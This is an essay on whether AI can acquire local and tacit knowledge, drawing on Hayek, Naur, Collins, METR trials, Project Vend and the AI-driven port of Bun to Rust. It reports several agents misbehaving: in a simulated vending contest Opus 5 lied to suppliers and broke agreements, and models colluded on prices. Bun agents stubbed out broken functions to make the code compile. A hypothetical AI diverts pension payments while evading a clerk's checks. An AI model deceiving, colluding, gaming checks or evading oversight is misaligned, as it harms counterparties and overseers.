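Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge to the model. Each manager has an information asset, and her café's ovens are worthless to anyone who lacks it. The knowledge is called inalienable if only the manager can hold it. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café's ovens unless the second manager is also present, so λ drops out of the manager's reward. Her reward is v/6 if headquarters owns the ovens and v/6 + αv/2 if she does, while headquarters' incentives are the same either way. The managers should therefore own their cafés, which is the model's version of Hayek's conclusion.

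Knowledge is alienable if its holder can transfer it. Headquarters can then own both the ovens and the knowledge needed to use them, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. In the model, this is the first of two channels through which AI favours central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention systems that learn from transcripts of expert workers, and Walmart's use of till data to learn what a local shopkeeper would once have known best. Meta's recordings of its staff and Google's purchase of Spirit's archive are attempts to make knowledge alienable.

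Transferring the knowledge does not always mean that headquarters should take control. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented a simpler version under the same title, with one entrepreneur and one headquarters. In that version, the best owner of alienable knowledge depends on whose effort adds more to the joint business and to what each could do alone.

AI also favours central control by increasing the amount of information that headquarters can process. Suppose there are N similar managers and headquarters can handle the information for only K̄ of them. Central ownership is certain to be better if:

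λ > (N/K̄) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 if it can handle fifty, and 1.2 if it can handle them all. A chain could therefore have good reason to centralise after installing AI even if its managers knew as much as before.

In the model, headquarters can acquire local knowledge and then own it, but the shipper's knowledge goes out of date within days, so headquarters would need a constant supply of new information. Tills provide this for sales, but they do not record what customers wanted and failed to find. Nobody has measured λ or α, so the model explains how AI could favour central control but not how often it will.

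### Predictions and early evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their clearest case of lost freedom is Mrs. Fields Cookies. In the 1980s, its headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff came to decide what each store stocked.

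The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. These figures fit the predictions, but nearly all the change came before language models, and mergers or cheaper imports could also have helped large chains grow. A larger chain also does not always give its managers less freedom, since a company can own a thousand shops and let each manager choose the stock. Mrs. Fields is better evidence of how decision-making changed, though it is only one company.

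Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict what AI will do. They expect some decisions to stay local because signals take time to travel, the law requires a human, or people want one. People on the spot also have an advantage in rare situations with little data and in periods of turbulence. But they wrote the paper for a volume about AI able to do all human cognitive work, and they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

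In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise control but argues that it could also decentralise it. He points out that much tacit knowledge is at headquarters. Staff at a franchise's central office know about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI gave a restaurant owner good demand forecasts and stock control, she might not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this in their model, but think central control will still be more attractive where coordination matters a lot.

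Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. Online marketplaces such as Amazon's and Shopify already give small sellers tools for payments and logistics while leaving business decisions to them. These sellers have more freedom than a Mrs. Fields manager, but the marketplace sets the fees and can close their accounts. Widespread use of AI would spread power only if users could change supplier, and Goldfarb's own forecast depends on competition between models and on regulation.

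Neither side says much about knowledge that nobody has yet. The Cosmos Institute, which names Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among the optimists about planning, retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother buys a toy for five dollars to quiet her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container. She had both in her kitchen but had not thought to combine them. Kirzner says she lacked alertness, and the Cosmos Institute doubts that anyone could program it, because it does not consist of drawing conclusions from known data. But a company could probably get similar results by experiment. A chain with a thousand shops can try an odd product in ten of them and see whether it sells, and an AI could suggest many such products at little expense.

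### An agent that can use the market

Boettke, the Cosmos Institute and Hayek argue against a planner who would replace the market. *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) argues that no planning body can replace the market, whatever AI it uses, because abolishing the market abolishes the entrepreneurs who direct resources. An AI agent that runs one business leaves those entrepreneurs in place and can trade with them. Boettke and Giguère expect firms to use AI for logistics, stock control and market analysis.

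The price system helps such an agent considerably. An AI that needs bottles can compare prices without knowing why glass has become expensive, just as it can buy chips without TSMC's know-how. It can also hire someone who knows which valve sticks and let that person decide when to replace it. Companies have always used local knowledge this way, by employing managers, so Hayek's argument does not show that such an agent couldn't run a company.

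Knowing prices will not be enough to make the agent rich, however. Anyone can buy bottles at the market price, and a business that knows only what its rivals know will usually earn no more than they do. Hayek's shipper made money because he knew something that others did not. An AI without such knowledge would need another advantage, such as lower costs, faster work or a scientific discovery. It might also run many copies of itself to gather local knowledge in many places at once.

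Hayek's argument would apply more strongly as the agent grew. If it bought one bottle maker, it could still check that firm's costs against other makers' prices, but if it bought them all, it would have to set the price itself, with no outside prices to check it against. An AI that wanted to run the whole economy would face the planner's problem in full, but it could become very powerful long before that. Large companies already have political influence without running the economy, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect greater economic concentration to bring more lobbying power.

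Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, applies Hayek directly to AI in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026). It argues that any attempt to gather people's knowledge for a centralised intelligence faces the same difficulty as central planning. Like Lee, it treats chess as an exception because nothing in the game is hidden, and it also treats mathematics as one. In other fields, it says, productive knowledge changes continually and belongs to those who do the work, so AI should be as distributed as they are. This conclusion also suits the company's business, since it sells tools for adapting models to a customer's own knowledge.

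The contrast with chess is useful, but the conclusion does not follow for every centralised AI. A developer could run a copy of one model in every shop of a chain. Each copy would use local knowledge, but the developer could still change or withdraw all the copies.

### An AI shopkeeper

Project Vend tested an agent in a very small market. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without telling the agent. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes instructions that told the agent to make a profit and warned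 that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop lost money in the first phase. Its steepest loss came after the agent bought a large number of metal cubes, which had become popular with the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. But the agent was good at finding suppliers, and quickly located two for a Dutch chocolate milk someone had asked for.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent gained a customer database, a better browser and a stock list showing what it had paid for each item. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, but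 newer models arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of each change.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

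Some of the errors in both phases involved local facts, but missing knowledge rarely explains the whole error:

| Error | Fact that mattered | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Charging $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where it was free | What was in the other fridge (local) | Missing knowledge at first, then poor judgement, because a customer pointed it out and the agent did not change course |
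| Offering a staff discount when almost all customers were staff | Who the customers were (local) | Poor judgement; the agent announced an end to discount codes after a customer objected, but brought them back within days |
| Telling customers to pay into an account that it had made up | The shop's payment details (local) | Missing knowledge, which the agent filled with an invention |
| Selling metal cubes at a loss | What the cubes cost (the shop's own records) | Failure to check before quoting a price |
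| Not taking up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online | The online price (published) | Poor judgement |
| Agreeing to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance | A 1958 American law against such contracts (published) | Failure to check the law |
| Offering a security guard $10 an hour | California's minimum wage (published) | Failure to check the law |
| Announcing that an employee had been elected chief executive | How colleagues had voted (local) | Poor judgement; the agent believed a claim without evidence |

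Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so treated customers as friends. Most of the problems in the table fit this explanation or look like carelessness, and better training and procedures could reduce both. The office also made local knowledge unusually easy to get. Customers messaged the agent all day and told it about the free Coke, whereas passers-by who saw cheaper drinks next door would buy them without telling the seller. Project Vend is good evidence that early agents misused local knowledge they had, but weak evidence about whether an agent could find such knowledge on an ordinary street.

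In the second phase, people still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. The agent also had to make purchases through a human. Some customers tried to trick it, which made the test harder than running most shops, though Anthropic's staff tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try, and they also found ways to get free goods.

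Newer models have done well in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and deals with late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. The headline score averages five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments.

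In a competitive version from summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a simulated San Francisco street and could e-mail one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers. It describes the $11,182 as profit, but a balance would normally include the agent's starting money.

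The result suggests that generosity, which cost Claudius money, is no longer a general weakness of AI agents. Opus 5 also gained an advantage by undercutting the agreed price without its rivals' knowledge. But the simulation provides less evidence about knowledge of a place. In Vending-Bench 2, sales depend on the day, season, weather and price, so an agent can learn the pattern by trying different prices over a simulated year. On a real street, an agent might also need to know that the school next door closes early on Wednesdays or that the office opposite is about to move.

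## Undocumented software and local workarounds

Even an agent that works only with software can need local knowledge, though not of things like when the school next door closes. Many banks and government offices still depend on old software whose design is partly undocumented, and their staff have often found ways around its faults that no manual mentions. This matters most to the text-and-networks view, according to which an AI will be strongest inside digital systems.

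An office might pay pensions with a program from the 1980s that cannot deal with people who have worked in two countries, so a clerk works out their pensions in a spreadsheet and types each result over the program's figure. She never does this on the evening before a payment run, because a colleague once did and the program paid everybody twice. A programmer who read only the code would learn that staff can override a payment, but not when or why they do it. If he wrote a replacement that copied the program's calculations and left out the override, people who had worked in two countries would get the wrong pensions.

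### Naur on the knowledge behind a program

Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, explained in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) why reading the code may not be enough. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone has a theory of an activity if she can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of the pension program could say what the override is for, why nobody fixed the calculation instead, and how best to change the program if the law changed.

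Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular computer. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program, notes on the code and extensive written discussion of the design, and it could ask the first group for advice. In several major cases, it proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and would have spoiled its structure. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made that structure useless.

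The second group made its mistakes because it had not seen which passages in the documentation applied to its problem, even though the documentation covered the neglected facilities at length. A language model might do better, since it can check each proposal against every page without getting tired, or it might make the same mistakes for the same reason.

Another of Naur's cases is closer to the bottling plant. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production, and adapted each copy to the customer's sensors and displays. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the company's fault-finders could clear up easily. The fault-finders had worked on the system for years and relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code. They could not think of any further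 documentation that would help them.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and giving useful results, and the loss becomes apparent only when somebody needs to change it. He thought it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to write a new program. He expected such cases to be rare, because new programmers nearly always learn something from the old ones.

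Naur's reason was that a good change depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He argued that people cannot reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can write down what makes two faces or tunes alike. This is a good argument against putting everything in a manual, but it is weaker against software that learns from examples, as face recognition does. His evidence also comes from a few cases he had seen or heard about. Finding out whether a model can form a working theory of a program requires experiments.

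### Experienced developers with AI help

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in 2025 with programmers who had this kind of understanding. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years on average. They listed bugs to fix and features to add, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was:

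S = (average time with AI allowed) ÷ (average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, while economists forecast a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts one of 38 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but after the trial the developers still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them, and noted that many were specific to this setting. Unwritten knowledge probably matters a lot in such a setting. The developers had each made an average of 1,500 changes to their projects, and some of the task descriptions were brief, so they could fill in much that an AI tool would have had to guess. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, AI sped developers up by 56 per cent when they built a very basic web server. That task required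 no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

The contrast fits Naur's view, but the trial could not isolate the effect of unwritten knowledge because everyone in it knew their project well. Such people are also fast without help, which leaves AI less time to save. A similar trial with newcomers to the same projects would be informative, since they lack much of the knowledge that the AI lacks.

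METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say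 how long any one task had taken.

METR therefore thinks the true saving is probably larger than measured. A reanalysis posted on a forum, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates the speedup at about 20 per cent, using values chosen to lean high. The tools probably stopped slowing experts down within a year, but nobody knows how much time they now save. Neither trial shows that the tools had learned what the experts knew, because the experts were there throughout to supply it.

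### Half a million lines in eleven days

Much larger jobs have since become possible. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude working at once produced a Rust version in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and puts the cost of the AI at about $165,000.

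This account comes from an interested party, since Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and made the model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. But outsiders can check part of it, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun.

The translation required knowledge that the Bun team had never fully written down. A program borrows pieces of memory and has to release each one exactly once, after its last use. Zig programmers mostly manage this themselves, and Sumner says part of the team's method was to "pay really close attention". Rust programmers have to make many of the rules for managing memory explicit. Agents therefore went through every field of every data structure in Bun, traced how the program used it and proposed a rule for how long its memory had to last. Two other agents checked each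 proposal for mistakes, and the results went into a file that all the agents could consult. Sumner also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and an agent turned the discussion into a guide. He read both the file and the guide.

This codification by machine succeeded because the code contained the evidence. Where Bun worked properly, its programmers had released memory at the right moment, so an agent could infer the rule by tracing what the code did. An agent could not infer the pension clerk's rule about payment runs this way, because the program runs the same on the evenings when she leaves it alone.

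Bun also had an unusually thorough set of automatic tests, with more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. The team had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. The tests let the agents check whether a change had worked without asking anyone. When the agents first ran them on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test to get the new version through.

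The tests supplied much of the missing specification but missed 19 known faults. In one case, an agent had used a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. In another, the old version ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, but the new one crashed. The team has fixed all 19, some only after users ran into them.

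For almost everything else, the agents could consult the old code. A translation is supposed to behave like the original, so an agent can translate code well without knowing why it behaves as it does. Naur was more concerned with what happens when a program has to do something new. Bun was also alive in Naur's sense, because Sumner had written the first version himself and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' work.

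Sumner's supervision mattered. When he told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced broken functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. These workarounds resemble the additions that Naur's second group wanted to make to the compiler. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The Bun port is strong evidence that agents can recover rules from working code, but it does not test whether they could revive a dead program. To test that, agents would have to make a substantial change to an old system that has few tests and whose programmers have all left.

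### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Most tasks inside an organisation come with less help than the Bun agents had. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives figures for tasks the company's researchers delegate to agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

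In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that even on the shortest tasks, which would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. He calculates that they succeeded without help on 80 per cent of tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average for the period. This does not contradict OpenAI's claim of progress, since the company also counted tasks in which people had helped.

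Agents can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80 per cent of coding tasks that take a person three hours. Naam calculates from a broader index of AI capability that GPT-5.6 Sol should complete four-hour tasks at the same success rate, which is 16 times the length he found at OpenAI. He acknowledges that the tasks differ and the comparison is inexact.

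Missing local knowledge probably accounts for some of this gap. Someone who writes a benchmark task has to put everything the agent needs into the instructions or the files, and usually adds an automatic check. A researcher who asks an agent to "rerun last week's experiment with the new data" may leave out which of four experiments she means and where the data is. But people also intervene because they change their minds, or because they are impatient and see a quicker way. OpenAI does not break the interventions down by cause, so we can't tell from its figures how many an agent could have avoided by asking one good question at the start.

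OpenAI also reports that its staff find agents very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, which a model could hardly have learned about from public text. Researchers now post fewer questions on one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. This evidence is partly anecdotal, and the questions may have moved to another staffed channel, though OpenAI knows of none. Still, it counts against the situated view, because it suggests that an agent with access to a company's code and error messages can often work out what a newcomer would once have had to ask a colleague.

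An agent that needs help can still make a large difference. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a later METR report on Anthropic, in which METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in AI progress there. METR relied on company data that outsiders cannot examine.

### Recovering a rule that nobody wrote down

In the pension office, an agent with full access could do much of what the Bun agents did. It could find the override in the code and search old versions of the program to find when somebody added it. It could then recalculate every pension and compare the results with the payments in the logs. If the two differed for a few hundred people, all with contributions from abroad, it would have a good idea of what the override was for. It could guess the formula from half of these cases and test it on the other half.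 Finally, it could run a copy of the program on invented pensioners, changing one detail at a time to see the effect.

This works poorly for rare events. Suppose the agent checks its reconstructed rules against n past payments, chosen at random, and gets every one right. The true share of errors, p, may still be above zero. The largest p that would give a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

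(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 payments, p could be as high as 0.03 per cent. An office that makes a million payments a month might then get about 300 wrong. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If a rule applies only when a country changes its currency, logs from an ordinary year will contain no examples of it.

An agent can partly make up for this by deliberately trying unusual inputs. Since the port, the Bun team has used a program that does this automatically. It has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times, and has led to around 15 proposed fixes. The method is good at finding crashes, because a crash is obviously a fault, but it cannot detect that a pension is £12 too low unless somebody has already specified the right amount.

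Rules that staff keep outside the system are harder to recover. The agent could read the clerk's spreadsheet if it knew the file existed and could open it, and a recording of her screen might help the agent find it. Neither would reveal an agreement she had made by phone with a foreign pension office. The logs would contain the resulting payments but not the reason for them, so the agent might correct a deliberate exception, thinking it was a mistake, or treat an old mistake as a rule and repeat it for thousands of people. The agent could settle most such cases by asking the clerk, if it thought to do so.

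Other systems are too dangerous to experiment on. Bun's tests filled the disk of the rented computer and crashed it several times, which did little harm because Sumner could start again. A failed experiment on a live payment system could leave people without money for rent. Testing on a copy is safer, but a copy of one bank's software does not include the other banks it exchanges payments with, or the staff who correct errors by hand each morning. Organisations can run the old and new systems side by side and compare the results before switching over, but this catches only differences that arise during the comparison.

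How much of this an AI would need to know depends on its goal. An AI that broke in could stop all the pension payments while understanding very little of the program. To divert a small part of them for years unnoticed, it would have to know that the clerk adds up the totals in her spreadsheet every Friday. It could copy the program and study it elsewhere for as long as it liked, but the copy would not reveal her workaround. Workarounds like hers can therefore protect an organisation by accident.

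An agent that the office itself had installed could ask her, but once she retired, the office might depend on the agent for what she had known. Sumner avoided a similar dependence by having the agents keep the new version of Bun close to the old one, so his team could still read and change it.

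## Craft skill and what text conveys of it

Unlike the pension clerk, who could explain her workaround to anyone who asked, a mechanic who can hear that a bearing is failing might describe the sound at length and still leave his listener unable to recognise it. This kind of skill is the most likely example of knowledge that a model cannot get by reading. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how scientists pass it on, and more recent experiments have tested what language models know of it and how well they can teach it.

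### The TEA laser

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which physicists soon called the TEA laser. Nobody else had got such a laser to work above about half an atmosphere. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how seven British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins interviewed scientists at these laboratories and at the five in North America that the technique came from. The laser suited his purpose because success was easy to recognise and building one was not a huge project. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

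Much was soon published about the laser, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one. Even then, the first attempt often failed. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

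Scientists twice told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn how to build the laser from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Language models may have the same limitation, because they learn from published details on almost every subject without any experience of building things.

Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short for the laser to work. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A visitor to another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

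The experts did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found too difficult. But a third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

All of this knowledge could be put into words. "Keep that wire short" is a simple instruction, and a model can now learn it from Collins's interview. Most of it was what Collins later termed relational knowledge, which nobody had realised newcomers needed. Some scientists also withheld information. One told him that an article always proves you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

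Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. He also mentioned a new, unusually detailed article with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had begun by phoning the authors to check the measurements.

The study is good evidence that written accounts of a new technique leave out things their writers have not noticed or do not want to share, but weaker evidence that text could never convey them. An agent with a laser on a test bench could discover the problem with the wire by experiment, as the inventors presumably did, if it thought to change the length. Collins (2001) found a similar case in measurements of sapphire, where missing tacit knowledge explained at least part of a long delay.

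### Skills that a country can lose

If skill passes mainly from person to person, it can die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew this conclusion from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of people who had designed them. They argued that if all design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. The physics would still be in libraries, but anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent the weapons rather than simply copy them.

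MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised their case for The Independent with a story about the Manhattan Project. Its physicists at first thought that producing the nuclear material would be the hard part and that designing the bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

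They acknowledge that the first designers of nuclear weapons had nobody to learn from and still succeeded, so losing the skill would make the work slower and more expensive but not impossible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions. The history suggests that lacking access to skilled people would delay an AI system, and that the length of the delay would depend on how many experiments it could run and how many people would work for it.

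### Fluency without practice

Collins also made one of the best arguments on the other side. He and Robert Evans developed the idea of interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do, gained by talking with them at length. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins argued that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn the language without such a body. A colour-blind person, for example, can learn to talk sensibly about colours because most people around him can see them.

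Collins tested the idea on himself after about two decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Interactional Expertise*, a secondary source, judges in a formal test could not reliably tell his answers from physicists' answers. The test showed that he could talk like a physicist, but it did not test whether he could build or repair a detector.

A language model has no body but an enormous amount of language, so interactional expertise seems to be the kind of expertise it should be able to acquire. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, partly agrees. He writes that in some senses "language contains practice", and that language models come much closer to human socialisation than older AI programs, whose developers interviewed experts and wrote down their rules. But he thinks models lack the upbringing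 in which a child learns, before any trade, what a lie is. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had the wrong date and a mistake in the title, one apparently did not exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. He allows that models might acquire something like an upbringing if they became good enough at understanding speech and recognising objects.

Collins became fluent through conversation, whereas models learn mostly from writing. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that this difference matters most at the frontier of a science, where experts decide what to take seriously largely by talking within closed groups. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One said that its author knew how to write a scientific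 paper, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations were incestuous, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity.

A model could check some of these signs by looking up the author's record and counting how often he cites himself. Collins and Thorne reply that it is hard to say how much self-citation is too much. In a related experiment, reported in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Thorne and colleagues gave customised versions of ChatGPT a collection of fringe physics papers and found the models easily swayed. The researchers also wrote the models' instructions for using the papers, so an ordinary chatbot that came across such a paper might be harder to sway.

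Collins and Thorne think that models often overcome a weakness only because people have written about it. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a very easy version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between doors on a game show, but about a year later models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this to new text about the puzzle or corrections by the developers, not to better reasoning. They then wrote a new version that models and people answered very differently, and predicted that models would soon answer it as people do. Their explanation is hard to test, because one can attribute almost any success to some text in the training data.

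Even if Collins and Thorne are right, the gap they describe is a time lag that shortens as people write down more of their conversation. They count e-mails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of conversation. The Spirit Airlines archive contains millions of these, so a model trained on it would learn how airline staff talk among themselves as well as what they publish. Developers would need similar archives from physicists or engineers to teach a model how those groups talk.

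### How models rate the senses and the body

Psychologists have tried to measure what models miss by learning from language. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings people had given in two existing surveys. The models received the same instructions as the people. The 18 scales included how exciting a word is, how strongly people experience what the word names by smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it.

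The researchers measured agreement by whether the model and a person put the words in a similar order. People also disagree with one another, so the fair comparison was the agreement between two people. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than another person did.

| Model | Training data | General scales, such as emotion and size (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
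|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement was worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people seldom describe their movements in words. This fits Polanyi's observation that a cyclist doesn't attend to the separate acts of riding.

Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on the scales that people's ratings link to vision, and the strength of that link explained about 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement. The figure was only about 26 per cent for Gemini's improvement on the text-only PaLM. Touch ratings were among those most closely linked to vision, so a model may learn something from pictures about how things feel. But GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and Xu and colleagues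 say they could not isolate the effect of images because the companies reveal little about training.

A model can also learn the ratings directly. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on people's ratings. They scored how closely it matched people on which words are alike in sensation and movement, with 1 being a perfect match. The score for English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings alone raised it to 0.58. A version trained on questions and answers about the senses improved much less when it had to give ratings. The model may therefore have learned more about filling in this kind of survey than about smell or movement in general.

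These experiments measure how well a model can reproduce what people say about their senses, which is different from having a skill. Someone who has never knitted still knows that knitting involves the hands. A model could match people's ratings of how strongly "bearing" is associated with hearing and still be unable to tell a worn bearing from a good one, while a model with poor ratings might give a mechanic excellent advice. The results are better evidence that text conveys limited information about bodily experience than that models cannot help with physical work.

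### Novices in a laboratory

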